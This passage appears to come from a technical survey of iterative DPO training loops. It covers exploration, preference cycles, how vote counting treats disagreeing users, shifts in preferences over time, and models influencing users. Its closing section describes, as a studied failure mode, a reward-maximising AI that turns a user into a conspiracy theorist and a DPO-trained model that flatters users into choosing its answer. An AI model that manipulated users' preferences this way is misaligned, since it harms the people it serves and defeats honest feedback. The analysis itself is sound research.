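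The same paper analyses pairing a random answer with the best of several others. In its model, this strengthens the training signal most when the policy is still far from the ideal. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model picked the best of the policy's own answers to replace the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. The resulting policy beat DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round beat the first in 52.1% of comparisons and DPO on the original data in 58.6%.

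### Answers the policy almost never gives

A loop cannot learn what users think of an answer that they never see. Sampling from the current policy does not solve this if the starting policy almost never gives the answer. With beta at 0.1, a score advantage of 1 makes an answer's odds 22,000 times higher under the target policy than under the starting policy. An answer that the starting policy gives once in 22,000 samples could have a probability of one half under the target policy, yet users would see it only about once in 11,000 pairs. With beta at 0.05, the same advantage multiplies the odds by 485 million.

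Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this problem can keep online DPO far from its target. They construct a case with two answers in which the policy has a substantial chance of staying well short of the target until the number of comparisons exceeds half of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. That threshold is about 6 comparisons when beta is 0.05, but about 134,000 when beta is 0.01. The theorem of Kim and colleagues does not remove this requirement, because it needs the size of every batch to exceed the coverage of the starting policy, which is very large here.

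XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to the DPO loss so that the policy deliberately explores answers that the data barely cover. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. The extra term lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, which leaves more for less familiar ones. Users' votes then determine whether the policy keeps an unfamiliar answer. With this exploration, the number of comparisons needed depends on the coverage of the best possible sampling distribution, even if the starting policy's coverage is poor.

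In a test on a model based on Llama 3 8B, three rounds of XPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can move these win rates by 3 or 4 points, so the test doesn't establish an advantage for XPO.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies. The main one is the best estimate so far. The second, called the enhancer, is chosen to produce answers whose difference in score from the main policy's answers is most uncertain, without moving too far from the main policy. If scores depend on $d$ features, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to bring the shortfall in the objective below $\varepsilon$, however poor the initial data. If the initial dataset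 is diverse, the second answer in each comparison can come from the reference model instead.

Nobody has a reliable formula for this uncertainty in a large neural network, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues list several, including using a version of the model from another point in training, sampling more randomly, and taking the best of several answers. These substitutes add variety but cannot replace real exploration. Taking the best of eight answers makes any one answer at most eight times as common, so an answer that appears once in 22,000 samples would still appear at most once in 2,750.

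Exploration may be unnecessary if beta is large. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a loop that draws one answer from the current best estimate and one from the reference model, with no bonus for novelty. The total shortfall from the target over $T$ rounds grows only as fast as log T, because the KL penalty prevents any candidate policy from making an answer much rarer than it was in the reference model, so no answer stops being sampled. But the bound on the shortfall includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when beta is 1 and 22,000 when it is 0.1. Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Passive sampling is efficient when the policy has to stay near the reference model, but can be very slow otherwise.

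In a live product, exploration also means giving some users answers that the developer has little reason to think they will like, a drawback that these proofs leave out.

### What the theorem assumes

The convergence theorem of Kim and colleagues rests on five main assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail with real users |
|---|---|
| Users share one stable preference that fits the Bradley-Terry model | Group preferences can be cyclic, and tastes can change between rounds |
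| Labels are random draws from that preference | Users can miss errors, and a reward model labels according to its own preferences |
| Some setting of the policy's weights produces the target policy | Raising the best answer's probability may also raise that of worse ones |
| Every round has enough comparisons | Few users react, and the threshold depends on a target that the developer doesn't know |
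| The starting model remains the reference | Developers often replace it between rounds, which changes where the loop ends up |

If no setting of the weights produces the target policy exactly, the theorem still holds with an extra error term. If the labels consistently reflect the preferences of someone other than the users, the loop converges just as fast, but to that person's target. Cyclic preferences are worse, because the scores that define the target policy no longer exist.

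The theorem also requires users to keep asking the same mix of questions and the target policy to give varied answers. The required batch size grows as that variety shrinks. For the job application letter, the target policy at a beta of 0.1 gives praise more than 99.9% of the time, so even perfect coverage would yield few pairs of different answers.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid this last requirement. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers chosen in advance to vary as widely as possible in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, the developer must know the relevant features and solve a separate design problem for every prompt, which is practical for a small set of prompts but not for everything users might ask.

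Even if every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the policy approaches the target policy, not that the target policy is good for users. With the letter prompt, users prefer praise, so better coverage and larger batches would only shorten the time before the assistant almost never mentions the missing qualification.

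## When rounds cycle, lose variety or misrepresent users who disagree

The proof that rounds of DPO approach the target policy assumes that users share one consistent set of scores and that the reference policy never changes. When users disagree or developers replace the reference, the learned policy can lose variety, cycle among answers without settling, or favour an answer that most users would vote against.

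### What refreshing the reference does

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, the starting policy gives each half the time, and beta is 1. A fully trained round of DPO then multiplies the reference model's odds of A by the users' odds, 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives A 60% of the time. If the starting policy stays as the reference, A's share remains 60% in later rounds.

If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the factors multiply. The odds are 1.5² = 2.25 after two rounds and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 after ten.

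| Share of answer A after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reference refreshed every round | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 98% |

A's share climbs even though users split 60 to 40 every time and the KL penalty holds each policy close to the one before.

For a reference that mixes the starting model with the current policy, let m be the weight on the current policy's log-probabilities. From an even start, the log-odds of A then follow

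$$L_{\text{next}} = m\,L_{\text{now}} + \frac{\log 1.5}{\beta},\qquad\text{and settle at}\qquad \frac{\log 1.5}{\beta\,(1-m)}$$

With m at 0.5, the loop ends at the same policy as a fixed reference with half the beta, and A's share settles at 69%. With m at 0.9, the share settles at 98%. It reaches 100% only with a full refresh, when m is 1.

### Identity preference optimisation

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses training loops that supply their own comparisons and reference policy. Most of its results concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose solution has an exact formula. According to Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, IPO's inventors wanted to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption and DPO's tendency to put all probability on one answer.

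IPO replaces an answer's score with its average win rate w(y), the chance that a user prefers y to an answer drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The solution is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

where ∝ means "after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". A developer reaches it by minimising a squared loss over comparisons:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

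Each comparison thus has a finite target gap. If A and B are the only answers and everyone prefers A, IPO at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148, and then stops, while DPO would keep raising them without limit.

The analysis then adds two settings to the loop. The first is the reference weight m from above, and the second is λ, the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. Every round trains to its exact optimum on unlimited comparisons, so any failure comes from the loop and not from noise.

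### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose an assistant asked for a film can suggest a comedy, a thriller or a documentary. A third of users rank them in that order. Another third prefer thrillers, then documentaries, then comedies, and the rest prefer documentaries, then comedies, then thrillers. Each user's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of users prefer comedies to thrillers, two thirds prefer thrillers to documentaries, and two thirds prefer documentaries to comedies. A policy that mostly suggests comedies therefore collects comparisons that favour documentaries. Once it has moved to documentaries, the comparisons favour thrillers.

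Let c be the margin above 50% by which each film wins, and let the starting model suggest all three equally often. An even policy is then a fixed point, because each film wins half of its comparisons overall. For IPO, a policy that starts near this point but not on it never settles there if

$$m^2+\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{c\,\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2>1$$

The paper also proves a contraction condition, under which every round brings any two policies closer together, so the loop converges from any start. For this cycle, it is

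$$m+\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\cdot\frac{c\,\lambda}{\beta}<1$$

With a margin of 0.3, each film wins 80% of the time. If sampling is fully on-policy (λ = 1) and m is 0.5, the loop is certain to converge when beta is above about 0.52. When beta is below 0.2, the fixed point is unstable and the loop oscillates. In between, a policy that starts close enough to the fixed point returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover other starting points. The paper measures the strength of an update by the inverse of beta, so its thresholds are about 1.9 and 5.

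Applying the IPO formula with beta at 0.125 gives this sequence:

| Policy after | Comedy | Thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Round 2 | 19% | 15% | 67% |
| Round 4 | 15% | 76% | 9% |
| Round 6 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Round 7 | 19% | 2% | 79% |

With beta at 1, the policy goes from the same starting point to 35%, 31% and 33% after three rounds and continues towards an even split. In the oscillating run, each new policy wins between 52% and 65% of comparisons with the previous one, so a developer who compares only successive versions would think the policy was steadily improving.

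Users with consistent rankings cannot produce a margin as large as 0.3. Each can hold at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the percentages of users holding each preference add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed 67%. A stronger cycle requires users whose own choices are cyclic, perhaps because they judge one pair by humour and another by length.

### The same cycle under DPO

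These IPO thresholds don't carry over to DPO's beta. When preferences are close to even, DPO turns a small lead into a gap about four times as large. At 60 to 40, with two answers sampled equally often, the gap is 0.41 for DPO and 0.10 for IPO. The DPO appendix of *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* accordingly has a stricter condition, in which the fixed point stops attracting nearby policies if

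$$m^2+\frac{16}{3}\left(\frac{c\,\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2\ge1$$

For the 80% cycle with m at 0.5, this happens at any beta of 0.8 or less. At the common setting of 0.1, even a fixed reference does not help much, because a fully on-policy loop would rotate if each film beat the next by as little as 54.3% to 45.7%.

The appendix also proves that DPO converges for some settings, but the guarantee is very conservative. It requires some off-policy sampling, and with three answers, a fixed reference and half the samples off-policy, it applies only when beta exceeds 72. Developers have no proof either way for most values between 72 and the point where oscillation begins.

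### When one answer takes over

Majority preferences usually follow a single ranking rather than a cycle. For any three answers in that order, people also usually prefer the first to the third at least as clearly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. The paper calls such preferences strongly transitive, and preferences based on Bradley-Terry scores always meet this condition. If the developer fully refreshes the reference every round, both IPO and DPO then converge to giving only the top answer, as long as people at least slightly prefer each answer to the next. Starting with a more varied model does not prevent this, because the starting model's influence fades with each round.

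With partial refreshing, the policy never collapses completely, but it can get arbitrarily close to collapse if beta × (1 − m) is small enough. Users with a minority taste then rarely get the answer they prefer, just as with a very small beta.

### Simulated loops with real ratings

The researchers used Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset to see how often these problems arise outside constructed examples. In it, people rated 35,331 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took 7,497 sets of four answers to the same prompt. For each pair of answers in a set, they chose one of the five ratings at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 cyclic ones, and they left out the rest.

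They then applied the update formulas to each set for up to 3,000 rounds per run. These experiments simulate policy updates on four answers without training a language model. Under DPO, cyclic sets oscillated more strongly with a smaller beta or more on-policy sampling, while refreshing the reference made little difference. In the transitive sets, variety fell mainly with a smaller beta and, to a lesser extent, with more refreshing. More on-policy sampling slightly increased variety on average, although in the theory it is mostly a cause of concentration.

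Only 1.6% of the sets were cyclic, even though judging each pair by a randomly chosen criterion makes cycles more likely. No user made these comparisons, so the figure doesn't estimate how common cycles are among users. Still, it suggests that loss of variety is a more common danger than cycling.

### How DPO counts votes

Disagreement can cause trouble without any cycle. Suppose 55% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins both of its pairwise votes by 55 to 45. But everyone prefers B to C, so B has the highest average win rate when all pairs are equally common:

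| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Ranking candidates by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result to DPO's implicit rewards, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears in the data. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the table put B ahead of A by 0.53. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability, DPO would give B 99.5% of the time, although most users prefer A.

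B is arguably a good choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% rank A last. But the result depends on how often C, which nobody ranks first, appears in the comparisons. B has a higher average win rate than A if C makes up more than 10% of the sampled answers, and a lower one if C makes up less. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution only if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Collecting more comparisons from the same distribution would not remove this dependence.

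In a loop, the sampling distribution changes every round. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often and remains the reference, with beta at 0.1 and unlimited comparisons, the rounds go as follows:

| | C's share of the sampled answers | A after training | B after training | C after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33% | 0.5% | 99.5% | Almost 0% |
| Round 2 | Almost 0% | 88% | 12% | Almost 0% |
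| Later rounds | About 1% | About 86% | About 13% | About 1% |

The first round nearly eliminates C, and B loses the easy wins that put it ahead. The policy switches from B to A even though no user has changed their mind. With real batches, the switch could take much longer, because only 1% of the pairs in round 2 compare A with B.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each respondent group's scores for the answer options and calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda winner under uniform sampling was an option that every group ranked second or third. The data reflect real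 disagreement, but over survey answers rather than chatbot answers.

### Strong preferences and small groups

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit of an answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. On average, users gain 1.2 points. If the minority gained only 1 point, users would lose 0.6 points on average. When each user picks the answer that is better for them, the comparisons are 80 to 20 against the information in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to tell the cases apart.

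Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general and identify a harmless case. If disagreement is random variation of the same kind for every answer, the learned ranking agrees with the average benefit. Problems arise when some answers divide people more than others. *MixDPO* (2026) makes a related point about groups. Common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones, so the overall result can improve while a small group's gets worse. The paper tries to address this by learning a distribution of preference strengths.

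In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, another third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average scores than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first by a tiny margin. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each length equally often, DPO would give medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a policy optimised for the average score.

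Borda counting also gives users a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table above, the 55% who want A could make A win instead of B by claiming to prefer C to B. That would cut B's average win rate to 45%, below A's 55%. Casual users are unlikely to do this, but an organised group might.

### What knowing the annotator adds

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to estimate the average score, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about users would help. Linking pairs of choices made by the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree and to partly correct the DPO loss. A product with user accounts could link choices this way fairly easily.

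If every type of user labels every pair, a modified DPO loss can recover the policy with the best average score. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use pairs on which they disagree. If four types chose independently and at random, they would all agree on only one pair in eight.

The researchers tested the modified loss on Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average score on 67.4% of test pairs, and the modified version's on 71.7%. The corresponding figures for separate reward models were much higher, at 89.6% and 93.9%. When developers can identify user types, the paper therefore suggests training a reward model for each, averaging their scores, relabelling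 the comparisons and running DPO on the result. This less direct route requires extra training and storage for every type.

Another option is to ask users for richer feedback, such as on three answers at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues on DPO with hidden user groups, which finds that two-way choices can fail to separate the groups and recommends this richer feedback. Users would have more to read, and fewer might respond.

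Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they combined the two kinds of label, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, down from 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

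They then used a version of this model to score answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, this method is biased against anything divisive, which could include the Pell Grant information.

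### Damping the rotation

Keeping the starting model as the reference stops small majorities from compounding, but it also limits how far the policy can move in total, even when users in every new round support the change. A fixed reference also does not reliably prevent cycles, as the DPO condition shows.

In the film example, where each genre wins two thirds of the time, the same condition determines what three further remedies would require. All three calculations assume a fixed reference and a policy already near the even split.

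| Remedy | What stability near the even split requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger beta | Beta above 0.38 | Less learning from clear preferences |
| Off-policy data | At beta 0.1, at most 26% of samples from the current policy | Fewer comparisons between the newest answers |
| Smaller updates | At beta 0.1, each round moves at most 13% of the way to its optimum | More rounds |

Raising beta has a serious drawback because it usually weakens the effect of feedback on all prompts. At a beta of 0.38, a 73% preference multiplies an answer's odds by only about 14, compared with 22,000 at 0.1. Using off-policy data loses some of the benefit of fresh answers. Smaller updates seem the least harmful choice where sampling takes little compute, but they require more rounds, and in a live product each extra round means releasing another model.

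### Seeking an equilibrium

A more ambitious reply changes the goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose answer a randomly chosen person prefers. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, and one exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the film example, the equilibrium policy suggests each genre a third of the time.

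Munos and colleagues first train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one a person would choose. Since it doesn't assign each answer a score, it can represent cyclic preferences and depends much less on how developers sampled the pairs. They then train the policy to win comparisons against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with a KL penalty that makes the equilibrium unique. When the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately, the final policy provably converges to that equilibrium. The method requires a separate preference network, which can misjudge new answers.

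Calandriello and colleagues show that a method much closer to DPO has the same goal. When both answers in each IPO comparison come from the current policy, training stops changing the policy only at the equilibrium of this penalised game. Ordinary online DPO generally does not share this property. When only two answers are possible, its stopping point matches the equilibrium only if users are split exactly evenly. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, online DPO can instead stop at its usual target policy.

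However, a loop with the right stopping point may not reach it. In the first table above, on-policy IPO kept rotating among the films and missing the equilibrium, which was an even split. For this reason, Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, a version that samples from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model.

Older game-playing methods often guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that deploying such an average takes enormous storage and computation. For example, the iterative method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) ends with a uniform mixture of the policies from every round, so a product would have to store all of those models and pick one at random for each request.

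Researchers have proposed many variants, including the self-play method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a way to seek the equilibrium while the model answers, without retraining it.

None of these methods specifically protects minorities. In the example with 55% and 45% of users, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always gives A, because A wins every pairwise vote. How often C appears in the data no longer matters, but 45% of users always get their last choice. A KL penalty softens this. With a beta of 0.1 and an even reference, the equilibrium policy gives A 55% of the time, B 41% and C 4%. These shares resemble the users' actual split only by coincidence, and a smaller beta would bring A's share closer to 100%.

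### A policy for each group

If users want different things, a developer can train several policies instead of one. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne and Polak, 2025) trains several expert policies with DPO and weights them according to the input. The training procedure infers which expert should learn from which comparisons, so nobody has to label the groups beforehand. However, the input must contain some clue about which group the user belongs to, and a request for "a film for tonight" contains none.

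Group distributional preference optimisation, a method described in *A-IPO* (2025), predicts how common each set of beliefs is among users, draws one at random, and answers accordingly. In the example with A and B, it could learn to give A 55% of the time and B 45%. This can be fairer over many requests, because both groups would regularly see their favourite. But if the policy cannot tell which group a user belongs to, only 50.5% of requests (0.55² + 0.45²) receive the user's first choice, compared with 55% if it always gives A.

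Training separate policies also divides the data. In the earlier example of short and long answers, casual users made up 90% of the population but supplied only 90 of the 290 reactions. A policy trained for them alone would no longer follow the specialists' tastes, but it would have less than a third of the data to learn from. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a developer could reasonably personalise film suggestions while giving everyone the same answer about the safe dose of a medicine.

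## When users' preferences change between rounds

The film loop cycled even though no user's taste changed. In a live product, collecting a round of feedback can take weeks, and users' preferences may change before they receive the next policy.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a programming assistant can return code with or without a line-by-line explanation. In January, 70% of comparisons favour the explanation, and by June only 50% do. This could have happened in three ways:

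- **Users' tastes changed.** People who started as beginners learned to read code and no longer need the explanations.
- **The mix of users changed.** Beginners prefer explanations 80% of the time and professionals 30%. If beginners fall from 80% of users to 40%, the average drops from 70% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. A change in what people ask for can have the same effect.
- **The model changed the users.** The code worked so reliably that people stopped checking it and came to see explanations as clutter.

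The same comparisons could arise in all three cases, but each calls for a different response. If tastes changed, the January comparisons are out of date. If the mix of users changed, those comparisons still describe beginners correctly, so the developer should reweight them instead of discarding them. If the assistant made people careless, training on their new preference would reinforce the carelessness. Meta's reward models became less accurate on later data, but the developer can't tell why from the drop alone.

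Following the same accounts over time can separate the first two explanations. To detect the model's influence, a developer has to give randomly chosen users a different model and compare how the two groups' tastes develop.

Small shifts in preference matter because a small beta magnifies them. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and beta is 0.1, a fall from 55% to 45% in support for one answer cuts its probability under the target policy from 88% to 12%.

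### How fast tastes change

Most training methods assume fixed preferences, although people's goals shift over months, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people returned about two years after rating chatbot answers and describing how they wanted AI to behave. The share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still fitted. Showing people their own words may have encouraged them to agree. The researchers had trained Llama 3.1 8B by DPO on everyone's 2023 ratings. When participants saw first answers from four models side by side, they chose the DPO-trained model 28.5% of the time and the version without that training 22.0%, though the DPO-trained model's longer answers explain much of the difference.

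More specific tastes seem to change faster. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated everyday preferences, such as food and work style, over 13 weeks. They also named six preferences that a planned experience might affect. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, and none of the ratings concerned chatbot answers.

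Language models are poor at noticing when a user's preferences change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested 25 models on simulated six-month histories in which a life event changed what the user wanted. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and when wrong, they tended to choose the outdated preference. A developer who uses a model to infer preferences from old conversations may therefore collect labels that are out of date.

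In pooled data, changes in individual users' preferences partly cancel out if some users shift one way and some the other. These changes matter more when the policy is tailored to one person, or when an event shifts everyone's preferences in the same direction.

### Following a moving target

When users' preferences change between rounds, each round has its own target policy, and a policy that has stopped changing no longer keeps up with the target. It is therefore better to judge the learned policy by its tracking error, which is the distance between the current policy and the current target, than by whether it reaches a fixed point.

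Theorists usually add up losses over time. Static regret compares a loop with the best single policy for the whole period, and dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round. Suppose users want answer A for 50 rounds and B for the next 50, and the loop earns a point each time it gives the answer they want. A policy that always gives A earns 50 points. No fixed policy could do better, so its static regret is zero, but its dynamic regret is 50. A loop that switches to B five rounds late has a dynamic regret of 5.

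If preferences jumped unpredictably every round, old comparisons would be useless and no method could keep dynamic regret low. Proofs therefore rely on a limit on the total change in preferences, called the variation budget. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies dynamic regret to DPO within a single long dialogue, where the user's intent shifts from turn to turn, and argues for giving older turns less weight.

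### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to changing preferences. They let each answer's Bradley-Terry score depend on time, so the chance that people prefer B to A at time t is σ(s(B, t) − s(A, t)). To estimate the scores at the current time T, they multiply each comparison's DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_{w,i})-\hat r(y_{l,i})\big)$$

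Here tᵢ is the time of comparison i, r̂ is the implicit reward, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

Their proof splits the error into a learning part, caused by limited data, and a tracking part, caused by out-of-date data. For a simplified policy with d features and n comparisons, and with the best discount for a variation budget of B, the shortfall in expected score is at most of the order

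$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas halving a standard bound for fixed preferences takes four times as many. The developer must also know the budget for preference drift in advance, and every period must supply enough data. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the budget grows along with the data and the bound stops shrinking.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, with beta set to 0.1, under three kinds of simulated preference change over 100 time steps. They measured how often the implicit reward ranked new pairs of answers in line with the latest preferences. This measure does not assess the answers the model writes.

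In one test, survey preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With a discount of 0.95, the model ordered more than 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. In a second test, the labels on UltraFeedback switched abruptly from one reward model's choices to another's. Discounting beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most labels. It made little difference when the switch reversed 70% of labels or fewer, and did no harm when nothing changed. Discounting also did better when the labels on Anthropic's dialogue data switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, but the researchers calculated that discount from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know.

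The survey test simulates a change in who answers, while the American respondents' own views stay the same. The loss uses only the date, so it cannot distinguish this from a change in taste. All three tests trained on a fixed dataset labelled with dates, and the researchers leave the online version to future work.

### How long the memory should be

With a discount of 0.95 per round, the weights 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 20, so the loop has an effective memory of about 20 rounds. A longer memory averages out more noise but makes the loop slower to adapt when preferences change.

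Suppose each round supplies 100 votes between A and B, and the developer retrains on all the discounted votes with beta at 0.1 and a fixed reference policy that gives A and B equal probability. The third column of the table shows how long the policy takes to favour B after support for A falls from 60% to 40%. The last column shows how much chance alone moves the policy when users are evenly split. A's share under the policy will be within the listed range two times in three.

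| Discount | Effective memory | Rounds to follow a reversal | A's share when users are evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 2 | 24–76% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 4 | 34–66% |
| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 14 | 42–58% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 69 | 46–54% |

Fourteen rounds is two weeks if the developer retrains daily and more than a year if monthly, so a discount copied from another product may be badly wrong. A product with more votes per round can use a shorter memory. But 100 votes may be too many to assume once the loop has settled, because a policy that gives A 98% of the time compares A with B in only 4% of its pairs. Few votes can then show whether users have begun to prefer B.

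Refreshing the reference also lets earlier rounds keep influencing the policy, even if each round trains only on the latest batch. With a mixed reference, the weight m on the current policy discounts earlier rounds. With a full refresh, earlier rounds are not discounted at all, so after ten rounds in which 60% of users favour A, the policy needs ten rounds of 60% support for B to return to an even split.

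### Adapting to simulated users

Two 2026 studies of personalisation changed a simulated user's preferences partway through. Neither used DPO.

In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) built a system that learns which product reviews to summarise for each shopper, while the language model that writes the summaries stays fixed. Their simulated shopper's interest moved steadily from one aspect of the products to another. The system's estimates of that interest lagged behind, but recovered better when the system chose reviews with some randomness than when it always chose the best match to its current estimate. This is consistent with the problem that a settled policy rarely tests alternatives. The shopper rated every summary using a noisy formula based on the same list of aspects that the system used. Roy and colleagues prove a bound on dynamic regret for their training loss, but note that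 it does not guarantee accurate estimates of the shopper's interests.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained Qwen3 4B by self-distillation on conversations with a simulated user. Their method compares the probability of each word in an answer before and after the model sees the user's next message, then moves the model towards the later probabilities. After 250 interactions, the user's preference flipped to its opposite, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model quickly reversed its behaviour. Real changes in preference are likely to be harder to follow, because the test used a single user who had a clear style preference and replied to every answer.

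Simulated users also differ from the people they imitate. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant using their profile and held its own conversations with the four models. Overall, it ranked the models in the same order as people did, but it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### When the model changes what users want

A training loop that tracks users' preferences perfectly can still go wrong if the model is changing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that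 maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences may not undo this, because he now sincerely asks for conspiracy theories.

Ordinary DPO does not train a policy to plan ahead like this, because it gives no credit for how an answer affects people's choices next month. It can still reward influence within a conversation, such as flattery that leads the user to choose an answer. And if users gradually come to like whatever they receive, repeated training will reinforce that change, even though the policy has no incentive to cause it.

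Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but exposure shifts their taste slightly. If the assistant always gave A, 60% would come to prefer A, and if it never did, 40% would. By chance, 52% choose A in the first round. With beta at 0.1 and an even, fixed reference, the loop continues as follows:

| Round | Users who prefer A | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 82% |
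| 3 | 56% | 93% |
| 4 | 59% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 6 | 60% | 98% |

In this example, users' final preference depends on the first round, although the policy settles and support for it rises as if the loop had discovered what they like. If 48% had chosen A in that round, the same users would have ended up preferring B. A beta above 0.2 prevents the shift towards either A or B, because the policy then responds too weakly to sustain it.

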